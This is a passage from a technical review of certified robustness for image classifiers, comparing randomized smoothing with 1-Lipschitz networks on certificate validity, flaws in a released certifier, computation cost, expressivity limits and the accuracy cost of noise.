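Randomized smoothing can instead certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. In the earlier example, with 99,000 of 100,000 votes and σ = 0.25, the certified radius was 0.572. By the half-space formula, the winner is guaranteed at least 60% of the vote up to a distance of 0.25 × (2.290 − 0.253) = 0.509. A Lipschitz network doesn't need this reduction in radius, because one pass on the altered picture gives its exact label.

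### How many samples a smaller α needs

Hu and colleagues also write that smoothing needs 100,000 extra passes for a false-positive rate α of 0.1% and that this number "increases exponentially for lower FPR". The formula for the largest possible radius with n samples, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), contradicts this. The radius stays the same if α^(1/n) does, so n has to grow only in proportion to ln(1/α). Lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles the number of samples.

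| Failure probability α | Samples needed for a maximum radius of 3.81σ |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 257,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 300,000 |

In the third row, α = 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the chance of even one false certificate in a test set of 50,000 pictures is at most 0.001. This requires about 2.6 times as many samples.

The table assumes a unanimous vote. When the vote is split, lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ requires about 2.4 times as many samples to keep the same allowance for sampling error. If the sample size stays fixed instead, the radius shrinks only slightly, from 0.572 to about 0.568 with 99,000 votes out of 100,000. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

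The number of samples rises steeply with the radius instead, roughly like exp(R²/2σ²) for large radii.

### Is the Lipschitz constant really an upper bound?

A 1-Lipschitz certificate is deterministic, but it is valid only if the constant L in the formula is at least as large as the network's true constant. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method does not meet this condition. It estimates the spectral norm of a weight matrix W by measuring how much W stretches one vector. The spectral norm is the most that W can stretch any vector, so the estimate approaches it from below. An estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large.

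Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with G = W and repeatedly replaces G with GᵀG. Each step squares the spectral norm of G, so after t steps this norm equals ‖W‖₂ raised to the power 2ᵗ. The Frobenius norm ‖G‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm. This gives

‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖G_t‖_F^(1/2ᵗ)

Suppose a matrix stretches vectors by 2 in one direction and by 1.9 in a perpendicular direction. If the power method starts from a vector lying almost entirely in the second direction, it gives 1.903 after five steps and 1.939 after twenty. Gram iteration gives 2.32 after one step, 2.05 after three and 2.001 after five. The starting vector was chosen to make the power method converge slowly, but nothing in the method's result reveals the error. If ten layers each had the power method's five-step error, the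 product of their constants would be 39% too low and every certified radius 65% too large.

This problem affects LiResNet and other designs that rely on the power method. Orthogonal layers avoid it, but constructing them can involve other approximations, such as the truncated series in SOC. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt uses reduced precision to save computation, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

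A Lipschitz constant that is too low inflates every radius certified for the network, whereas an unlucky smoothing run affects only one image. But the weights are fixed after training, so a sound upper bound on the constant has to be computed only once.

### Flaws in a working certifier

The code may contain errors even if the formula is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues released for GloRo networks.

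The first was a bug in the calculation of Lipschitz constants for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained a non-robust network on MNIST to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel, so the true Lipschitz constants stayed essentially the same. But the program began to compute very small constants and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58.

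Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified pictures, out of a test set of 10,000. The share of successful attacks was therefore smaller than the certified share, although Brau and colleagues describe it as greater. Someone could use the bug to publish a network that appears robust to anyone who checks it with this program. The trick can still work after robust training if the attacker chooses the initial weights.

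The second flaw was in the check on individual pictures. The program certified any output in which all the scores were equal, although such an output has a margin of zero and should have a certified radius of zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero, and the program will certify it at any radius. Tobler and colleagues confirmed this on networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

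The third flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision and range. When the weights were extremely small, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero, so it would certify an unlimited radius for any positive margin. Tobler and colleagues reported the first two flaws, which were ordinary bugs, to the developers, but they consider the third an unavoidable result of using floating-point numbers in the certifier.

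Their replacement is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about the code. It first computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant for each pair of labels, using a method that is slower than GloRo's but cannot underestimate the constant. It then compares these bounds with the network's scores for each picture. Dafny's verifier has checked that if the program returns "Certified" for a set of scores and a radius, no input that produces those scores can change label within that radius. The program calculates with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the certifier.

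The proof covers networks made of dense layers and ReLU, not the large convolutional designs with the best results. It also treats the network itself as a function of exact real numbers, but ordinary hardware rounds when it computes the network's scores. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

### Rounding can also invalidate a smoothing certificate

The failure probability α covers only sampling error. The proof behind the smoothing radius assumes that each noisy copy is the exact sum of the image and the noise, but a computer rounds that sum, and the rounding can reveal information about the original image.

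In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart near 0.7 but only about 10⁻¹⁰ near 0.001. Adding noise of about 0.001 to a colour value of 0 can produce any of the finely spaced numbers near 0.001. Adding noise of about −0.699 to a colour value of 0.7 also gives a result near 0.001, but only at multiples of the coarser spacing. The last digits of the noisy value therefore contain information about the original value.

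A base classifier could, in principle, use the last digits of thousands of colour values to identify which picture the noise was added to. It could then give every noisy copy of x one label and every noisy copy of a nearby x′ another, which the theorem rules out for exact arithmetic. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a classifier, but the claim that smoothing works for any base classifier is strictly true only for real numbers, and taking more samples does not change that.

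### What certification costs

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture on one graphics card. At that rate, their 500 ImageNet pictures take about 15 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take 64 days. Hu and colleagues certified the full set with LiResNet in less than a minute. The hardware and networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the difference comes from the number of passes through the network.

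Randomized smoothing is still slow to certify on faster hardware because base classifiers have grown too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image for standard smoothing with a vision transformer on an A100 GPU. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 691 seconds even with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small.

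In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, predicting a label without a radius from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and was 65% accurate. An operator could therefore certify a sample of images in advance and use this faster procedure in deployment. New images would then get no radius, whereas a Lipschitz network gives one with every prediction.

### A comparison on street scenes

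Computation time matters more in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on this task. They built a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation network, using orthogonal layers from Orthogonium. It took 136% longer to train than an ordinary network with batches of 30 images, and 9% longer with batches of 100.

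Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius. The attacker has to divide one total change among all the pixels. If an attack of length ε changes the labels of a group of pixels, the sum of their squared radii can be at most ε². Suppose three pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, and ε is 0.1. The attacker might change the label of any one of these pixels. The two smallest squared radii add up to 0.0085, which is below ε² = 0.01, but adding the third gives 0.0149, so the attacker can change at most two of the three labels.

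For a whole picture, the program sorts the correctly labelled pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, until the next one would push the sum past ε². The number of pixels counted is the most an attack could spoil, and the remaining share is the certified pixel accuracy. This figure is conservative because it allows for every change of length ε in the scores, including changes that no altered picture could produce.

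The smoothing method in the comparison was SegCertify, which takes a vote at every pixel and controls the chance of any false label in the image. A pixel without a clear enough vote gets no label, and Massena and colleagues counted it as an error. The images were 1024×1024-pixel street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

| L2 radius | Method | Passes per picture | Seconds per picture | Certified pixel accuracy |
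|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | about 0.1 | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 60 | 59.8 | 53.5% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 80 | 62.1 | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | about 0.1 | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 60 | 60.3 | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 120 | 63.3 | 84.8% |

With 60 passes, smoothing was far behind the Lipschitz networks. With 80 passes at radius 0.1 it led by 1.3 points, and with 120 passes at radius 0.17 it led by 7.5. The 1.3-point lead is uncertain because the smoothing scores come from only 100 images, while the Lipschitz scores come from the whole test set.

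The few extra passes raise accuracy so much because they allow SegCertify to use much less noise, which makes the labels more accurate. SegCertify has to split α = 0.001 among about a million pixels. If it splits α equally, 60 unanimous votes prove a vote share of only 0.71, and certifying a radius of 0.17 then requires σ to be above 0.31. With 120 unanimous votes, the provable share rises to 0.84 and σ can be as low as about 0.17.

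Massena and colleagues describe their method as about 600 times faster than smoothing. Most of the difference comes from the time smoothing spends on a statistical test for every pixel. Going from 60 to 120 network passes added only 3 seconds to a total of about 60. Faster tests could reduce the difference considerably, although smoothing would still need 60 to 120 times as many passes. Another smoothing method for segmentation, LocalizedLP, used 153,600 samples and took 1,204 seconds per picture.

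The radii in this comparison are tiny for pictures of this size. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the picture, moves each colour value by about 0.014 of a grey level. Pixel accuracy can also be high even when results on small objects are poor. For the "person" label, Massena and colleagues computed the worst possible intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. It was 47.4% without an attack, 11.4% at radius 0.05 and 3.8% at radius 0.1.

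They also tested polyp detection on endoscopy images. A pass took about 0.05 seconds, fast enough for live video during an operation. But the certificate guaranteed only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels at radius 0.1, and no more than 87% at radius 0.3. These guarantees are too weak to be of much help during an operation.

### The same network certified both ways

In the Cityscapes comparison, smoothing was applied to an ordinary network, so its higher scores might reflect a better network rather than a better certificate. Massena and colleagues therefore applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network. They segmented 128×128-pixel pictures of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, with a radius of 0.1 and α = 0.01, and chose the best noise level for each number of samples.

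On this network, smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples per image to beat the certificate from the global Lipschitz constant, and at that point it was about 2,000 times slower. In the Cityscapes comparison, smoothing used at most 120 samples, so its advantage there probably came from its unconstrained base network.

Other results support this explanation. When Massena and colleagues trained an ordinary network and a Lipschitz network purely for accuracy on Cityscapes, the ordinary one labelled 94.4% of pixels correctly and the Lipschitz one 92.1%. Mean intersection over union, which gives every label equal weight, was 64.6% for the ordinary network and 51.8% for the Lipschitz one. This Lipschitz network's margins were too small for useful certificates, so they used a different loss setting for the less accurate one in the table. They conclude that Lipschitz networks are best when computing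 time is short, and that smoothing can reach higher scores when there is plenty of time.

### Faster smoothing and the guarantee it keeps

Several methods are meant to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. The simplest is to take fewer samples and accept a smaller radius, which keeps the guarantee valid. Input-specific sampling chooses the number of samples separately for each image. Voráček's confidence sequences give a lower bound that stays valid however often the program checks it, so sampling can stop once there is enough evidence.

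Other methods replace the votes with an approximation. Accelerated Smoothing trains a second network to predict the vote counts. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS) calculates an approximate distribution of the network's outputs under noise. The LBS paper compares all of these at σ = 0.5. In the table, every method except LBS uses a base classifier trained on noisy images.

| Method | Seconds per CIFAR-10 picture | Seconds per ImageNet picture | Reported certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | What the bound covers |
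|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 9.8 | 123.5 | 41.4% | the actual votes |
| Input-specific sampling | 6.6 | 109.9 | 39.3% | the actual votes |
| Confidence sequences | 1.2 | 24.9 | 40.9% | the actual votes |
| Accelerated Smoothing | 0.4 | 6.2 | 48.1% | no formal guarantee |
| LBS | 0.7 | 10.8 | 81.1% | samples from an approximation |

Confidence sequences are the most useful of these. They cut the time by a factor of eight on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, and their scores stayed within 0.6 points of standard smoothing at every radius tested. Accelerated Smoothing is faster per image, but generating the training data for its second network took 180 to 190 hours.

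LBS appears to be both fast and far more accurate, so its guarantee needs a closer look. It runs an ordinary network once and treats the network's features as if they changed linearly when noise is added. This gives a normal distribution for the scores, which LBS replaces with a Dirichlet distribution over sets of label probabilities that add up to 1. It draws 100,000 such sets, counts how often one label has the highest probability and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the count.

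The bound therefore covers chance in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's actual answers to noisy pictures. A theorem in the paper limits the error of the final replacement when the scores vary little, but not the error of the straight-line assumption, and LBS subtracts neither error from its vote share. The straight-line assumption is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of about 28. In the earlier example of an ordinary network, a change of 0.07 was enough to alter the label.

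The paper's own results show how large the error can be. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, standard smoothing found a provable majority for the correct label on only 8.4% of the pictures, while LBS reported one on 85.4%. So for at least 77% of the pictures, LBS relied on a majority that 100,000 actual votes did not confirm. On ImageNet, the two figures were 0.4% and 67.0%.

LBS also reports 75.2% certified accuracy at radius 1 on CIFAR-10 for an undefended network. But Carlini and colleagues note that modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy against changes half that size. LBS's radii are best treated as estimates, and its scores should not be ranked alongside certified accuracy from either family.

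Confidence sequences are the fastest method in the table that keeps the full guarantee. At 24.9 seconds per image, they would still need about two weeks on one processor to certify the ImageNet validation set, which LiResNet certified in under a minute.

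## Does the Lipschitz constraint limit accuracy?

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) puts the clean accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 above 95%. The best network in the *Recipe* paper by Hu and colleagues reaches 87.0% clean accuracy and 78.1% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The gap in clean accuracy may exist because 1-Lipschitz networks cannot represent a better classifier, or because they can represent one but cannot learn it from 50,000 training images. It may also come from current architectures and training methods, which could still improve.

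### The constraint excludes no decision boundary

Every ordinary classifier has a 1-Lipschitz counterpart with the same accuracy, because dividing the network's scores by its Lipschitz constant does not change its predictions. Béthune and colleagues prove that if two classes are a positive distance apart, some 1-Lipschitz network classifies both without error.

They also tested this in practice by training a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels until it reproduced 99.96% of the labels. Random labels have no pattern, so the network had to bend its boundary around individual images. On real CIFAR-10 labels, a small 1-Lipschitz network tuned for accuracy reached 88.2% on validation images, slightly above the clean accuracy of Hu and colleagues' much larger network, whose training also had to produce wide margins.

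The constraint matters more when the size of the output counts than in classification, which uses only the order of the scores. For example, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot approximate x² over a wide range, because the slope of x² grows beyond 1.

The distance between the classes still limits certified accuracy. Suppose each input is a single number, with a "cat" at −1 and a "dog" at 1. The score f(x) = x, positive for "dog", labels both correctly and certifies a radius of 1 for each. Moving the boundary from 0 to 0.4 raises the cat's radius to 1.4 and lowers the dog's to 0.6. Certified accuracy can be 100% at any radius below 1, but no classifier can exceed 50% at a radius above 1. This limit applies to every certification method, including smoothing.

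Leino notes that images with different labels in the standard benchmarks lie much further apart than the radii researchers try to certify, so perfect certified accuracy is possible in principle.

### Why ReLU loses slope

Most designs keep every layer 1-Lipschitz, which is stricter than requiring only the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz. A ReLU network can meet this condition without changing any predicted label, because scaling down each layer's weights and adjusting the biases to match only scales down the final scores. But the slope of the scores may then fall far below 1, which shrinks the certified radii.

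An ordinary ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the weight matrices before and after the activation each have spectral norm √2. Scaling both to norm 1 reduces the output to |x|/2, which halves every radius certified from this score. The MinMax activation avoids this loss. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, and MinMax sorts them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|, with both weight matrices at norm 1.

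Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove that a ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 cannot compute |x| exactly, however deep it is. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the network's gradient would need length 1 almost everywhere. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes back, so every layer would have to preserve its length. ReLU sets a gradient component to zero wherever its input is negative, so every unit that affects the output would need a positive input. ReLU would then change nothing, and the whole network would be linear. But |x| is not linear, so these networks can only approximate it, although Anil and colleagues found that extra layers improve the approximation. The theorem covers every activation function that acts on one value at a time and never decreases.

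Anil and colleagues proposed replacing ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MinMax. They compared activations on a cone-shaped target function for which a perfect network would score 1. With 512 input dimensions and seven layers, ReLU scored 0.49, MinMax 0.88, and sorting the entire layer 1.00.

The effect also appears on real images. When networks were trained on MNIST with an allowed Lipschitz constant of 10, the steepest slope of the ReLU network was closer to 8. In the worst case, about 10% of its units were active for every image and so acted linearly.

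### Universal approximation and its gaps

A family of networks is a universal approximator of 1-Lipschitz functions if it can match any such function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, without itself breaking the constraint. Anil and colleagues prove this for GroupSort networks with a single output. They first show that a family qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- For any two inputs, some network in the family takes any pair of values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take there.
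- For any two networks f and g in the family, the family also contains max(f, g) and min(f, g).

A single linear layer meets the first condition. A larger network meets the second by running f and g side by side and sorting their outputs.

The proof requires each row of the first weight matrix to have length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of later matrices to add up to at most 1. Most practical L2 networks limit the spectral norm instead. Running two networks side by side stacks their first matrices, which can break the spectral limit. For example, two stacked identity matrices have rows of length 1 but a spectral norm of √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral limits are also universal.

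Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a simple function that MinMax networks with spectral limits cannot compute exactly. Its graph is a zigzag:

N(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ −½, −x for −½ ≤ x ≤ ½, and x − 1 for x ≥ ½

MinMax is the absolute value in rotated coordinates, so the first activation that changes anything folds the number line at some point x₀. Two inputs that are δ apart and equally far from x₀ on either side agree in one coordinate after the fold. Their feature vectors are therefore at most √(1 − θ²)·δ apart, where θ is that coordinate's nonzero weight. Later 1-Lipschitz layers cannot increase this distance. But when δ is large, N changes by δ − 2 between the two inputs, which eventually exceeds √(1 − θ²)·δ as δ grows.

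The argument applies only if inputs can be arbitrarily large, but pixel values are bounded. Between −3 and 3, N rises by only 4 over a distance of 6, so the argument does not rule out a fold there. Prach and Lampert trained small networks on that interval, and the MinMax network still visibly failed to fit the zigzag. The evidence for bounded inputs is therefore experimental, and Anil and colleagues' question remains open.

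Prach and Lampert then designed an activation with the zigzag shape and proved that it can express every piecewise-linear 1-Lipschitz function of one variable. They compared it with MinMax for three layer types on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. At radius 36/255, the new activation had higher certified accuracy in seven of the nine cases, but the average gain was 0.2 percentage points and the largest was 0.9. MinMax's inability to express some functions therefore does not seem to be what limits the accuracy of these classifiers.

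### Residual layers make ReLU usable again

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, recover universal approximation with ReLU by using it in CPL-type residual layers, which subtract a ReLU-based correction from their input. Anil and colleagues' theorem does not apply because such a layer as a whole does not act on each value separately. With suitable weights, one of these layers outputs the larger of two values followed by the smaller, which is the MinMax operation.

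Their first theorem allows unlimited width and depth, but it puts no explicit limit on the linear map that feeds the input into the residual layers. Existing implementations limit that map's norm to 1, so the theorem does not show that these networks are universal.

A second theorem fixes the width at d + 3 for inputs with d values, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10, and explicitly limits every part of the network. The proof uses the fact that any continuous piecewise-linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions. The network carries a copy of the input through all its layers and computes one linear function at a time, keeping the running minimum and maximum in its three extra values. A more complicated function needs more layers, but the width stays at d + 3.

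Both theorems concern networks with a single output. Murari and colleagues extend the first to several outputs, but the approximating network may then have a Lipschitz constant above 1, so the usual certificate would not hold.

In principle, single-output networks can certify every picture in a finite set at radius ε if pictures with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Each label has its own network, whose score approximates the negative of the distance to the nearest picture with that label. The approximation must be close enough for the certificates to hold. However, this classifier returns the label of the nearest stored picture, and it is not guaranteed to do well on new ones.

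In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) study L∞ attacks, which can change every input value by up to a fixed amount. They prove that standard Lipschitz networks, whose activations act on one value at a time, cannot certify an L∞ radius above 1/(2d) on some datasets labelled by a logical AND of d inputs, although a radius of ½ is possible. With 3,072 inputs, the limit is about 0.0002. This result does not imply such a limit for L2.

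### Corners in the boundary waste radius

Even a network with the right decision boundary may certify less than the true distance to it. MinMax, ReLU and the β-Abs function in LipNeXt produce piecewise-linear scores, whose level curves are made of straight segments. The points at a fixed distance from a boundary with a corner form a rounded curve around that corner, which straight segments cannot match exactly. Leino proves that Lipschitz certificates therefore cannot be exact for piecewise-linear networks in general.

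Suppose one class occupies the region where x₁ and x₂ are both negative, and another class occupies the rest of the plane. The score f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) is 1-Lipschitz and zero on the boundary. At the point (0.8, 0.8), it certifies a radius of 0.8, but the nearest boundary point is the corner at (0, 0), which is 1.13 away.

Leino shows that the waste grows with the number of flat surfaces that meet at the corner. In the d-dimensional version of this example, the certified radius is below ε everywhere inside a cube of side ε that touches the corner from outside the first class. Only the points within ε of the corner are truly vulnerable, and they fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten. In ten dimensions, almost all of the cube is therefore robust at radius ε but not certified, including points more than 3ε from the boundary.

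A network can round off the level curves by using many more linear pieces, so tight certification takes more capacity than the boundary itself needs. Leino suggests using smooth activation functions instead, and proves that Lipschitz certificates can be exact for any boundary if the score need not be piecewise linear. The example shows how large the waste could be but does not measure how often images lie near such corners in a trained network.

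### Do these networks underfit or overfit?

A theorem that Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 is another argument for more capacity. As Hu and colleagues summarise it in their work on ImageNet, a smooth boundary needs d times as many parameters as one that need not be smooth, where d is the number of input values. If an ordinary network needs roughly one parameter per training image, a smooth one needs about 154 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 193 billion for ImageNet. These figures are crude because they ignore constant factors and treat all the colour values as independent, although neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

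Prach and Lampert doubt that the theorem applies here, because it concerns networks that fit the noise in their training data perfectly. A classifier has to do well on new images and need not reach zero training loss.

Early experiments suggested that 1-Lipschitz networks lacked capacity. Hu and colleagues report in the *Recipe* paper that LiResNet gained little beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, and that at this size it could not even overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suspect that small overestimates in the layers' Lipschitz bounds compound with depth and restrict the network too much. They added eight dense layers near the end of the network to address this problem. Prach and Lampert likewise wrote in their 2023 paper on activations that fitting the training data seemed harder than generalising from it.

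A year later, Prach and Lampert (2024) reached a different diagnosis in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They report that 1-Lipschitz architectures can overfit robustly, fitting the training images with certified margins but doing much worse on test images. The same architectures generalise well only when they do not have to be robust. These experiments typically ran for 3,000 epochs, three times as long as those in their earlier paper.

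The loss function helps explain how both observations can be right. Béthune and colleagues trained one architecture on 2% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set and varied the inverse temperature τ in the cross-entropy loss. With a low τ, the network underfitted, and training and validation accuracy stayed close together but levelled off early. With a high τ, it fitted the training images more closely but needed more of them to close the gap between training and validation accuracy.

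A high training loss is not in itself evidence that a network lacks capacity. In the example with a cat at −1 and a dog at 1, the 1-Lipschitz score f(x) = x is perfect, yet its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−τ)), which is 0.31 at the default τ = 1 and 0.00005 at τ = 10.

### Why robustness needs more data

Prach and Lampert prove that a robust classifier can exist but be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. In their construction, every input has d − 1 large values, each 1 or −1, and one tiny value. An arbitrary rule φ assigns a label of 1 or −1 to every combination of the large values, and the tiny value is that label times a small number δ.

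An ordinary classifier needs no training, because the sign of the tiny value always gives the correct label. An attacker can erase that value with a change of length δ, so a robust classifier has to use the large values. A classifier that computed φ would be right on every input and robust to any change shorter than 1. But φ is an arbitrary table with 2^(d−1) entries, and each training example gives at most one of them.

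With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 values per input, which gives the table about 4.2 million entries. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these entries, and any learning method can only guess the rest. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is therefore at most 50.6%, although its ordinary accuracy can be 100%.

The theorem concerns arbitrary tables, not photographs, so it does not give a limit for CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert looked for a milder version of the same effect in real data. When they projected images onto directions that contain only a tiny part of the variation between them, an ordinary network could still classify the projected images accurately. A small attack can overwrite the information in these directions, so a robust classifier has to learn from the remaining, larger features, which seem to need more examples. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and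 CIFAR-100, larger training sets reliably raised robust accuracy, and Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of data is the main factor determining it.

Béthune and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers that abstain below a margin m have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Some finite number of training examples therefore guarantees good test accuracy, however large the network is. But for CIFAR-10 images and m = 36/255, their formula gives a VC dimension above 10^5000, so the guarantee has no practical use.

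### What generated data adds

New labelled photographs are expensive, so researchers enlarge the training set with pictures from diffusion models. In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on each dataset's own training pictures and used it to generate new ones for each label. They then used an ordinary classifier to score how well each picture matched its label, and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%.

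LiResNet had already used generated images, from an older diffusion model, and reached 70.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. The new network reached 78.1%, and better use of generated data accounted for 2.5 of the 8.1 points gained. LipNeXt, a newer design, reaches 73.2% without generated data. LipNeXt and the new network differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that extra training images can help more than a newer architecture.

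The diffusion model was trained only on the original training pictures, so its output contains no new observations. It can help only to the extent that what it fills in between those pictures matches real photographs. Prach and Lampert's theorem covers every learning method, including one that first trains a generator, so generated pictures would not help with their arbitrary table. But the filter did add outside information, because its classifier had first been trained on 940 million other pictures, and some of the gain may come from those.

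### Why attention does not fit

Ordinary image classifiers have also improved by adopting transformers, whose central operation is self-attention. For each position in the image, self-attention computes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on the image. According to Brau and colleagues, attention is the only standard layer without a finite Lipschitz constant.

A layer with one number per position and no learned weights is enough to show the problem. Position i outputs

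y_i = Σ_j p_ij·x_j, with p_ij = exp(x_i·x_j) / Σ_m exp(x_i·x_m)

Let three positions hold the values t, c and −c. At t = 0, the first position gives all three equal weight and outputs 0. If t rises slightly, the weight on c grows and the weight on −c falls. The slope of the first output with respect to t is

(1 + 2c²) / 3

at t = 0. It is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, so no single constant covers all inputs. The softmax function that produces the weights is not to blame, since its own Lipschitz constant is only ½, as Luo and colleagues show. The slope grows because the layer multiplies its inputs by one another before applying softmax.

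Pixel values are bounded, so the constant is finite, but it is still large. A CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 norm of up to 55, and at that norm the slope in this example can reach about 1,000. For the same margin, a certificate based on that constant would be about a thousandth the size of one based on a constant of 1.

Researchers have proposed versions of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues tried several in their work on ImageNet, and none came close to LiResNet in certified accuracy. In the *Recipe* paper they considered another substitute, the Spatial-MLP, which also mixes information from distant positions but uses the same learned weights for every image instead of adapting them to the content. It is therefore a linear layer with a computable spectral norm. Their final design instead adds large dense layers to LiResNet, and LipNeXt mixes positions by shifting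 channels. Smoothing doesn't restrict its base classifier in this way, so the classifier can be an ordinary transformer.

### Which limits have a proof?

The distance between classes is the firmest limit on L2 certificates, but the benchmark classes are far enough apart that it does not explain current certified accuracy. The proofs about ReLU, piecewise-linear scores and standard attention rule out particular building blocks or show that they certify a smaller radius than necessary. None of these proofs sets an upper bound on the certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks as a whole.

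The need for more data has been proved only for artificial problems. For photographs the evidence is experimental, but the experiments agree with one another and with another observation by Prach and Lampert, that layer designs with very different computational requirements reach similar robust accuracy. It is less certain that Lipschitz networks lack capacity, because the same kind of network can underfit or overfit depending on its loss and training. The evidence that Lipschitz attention performs poorly is purely empirical, and a better substitute could overturn it. Hu and colleagues make the same point about the gap between Lipschitz networks and smoothing, which nobody has shown to be a fundamental limit of deterministic certification.

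## What does the noise cost a smoothed classifier?

Raising σ increases the certified radius for any given vote share, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. Colour values in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, so the noise varies more than the picture at σ = 0.25 and about five times as much at σ = 1. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures, but the smoothed classifiers still lost a large share of clean accuracy.

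| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 57% |
| 1 | 47% | 44% |

On CIFAR-10, classifiers smoothed with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 both certify 22% of the test set at radius 1. An image needs 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.5 and only 84.1% at σ = 1, but the heavier noise makes images harder to classify, which cancels the benefit of the lower threshold. At radius 0.5, the σ = 0.5 classifier certifies 43% of the test set and the σ = 1 classifier 34%. At radius 1.5, they certify 8% and 14%, respectively.

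In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) measured the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 up to σ = 3. In the third column of the table, a wrong label counts as a radius of zero.

| Noise level σ | Mean radius, correct pictures | Mean radius, all pictures | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
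| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The mean radius over all pictures peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. Beyond that, errors lower the mean by more than the extra noise raises it. The majorities for correctly labelled pictures also shrink, since their mean radius falls from 2.8σ to 0.6σ.

### Why some classes lose more than others

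Noise in principle does not harm a classifier with two classes and a flat boundary between them, because smoothing leaves every label unchanged and certifies each input's full distance to the boundary.

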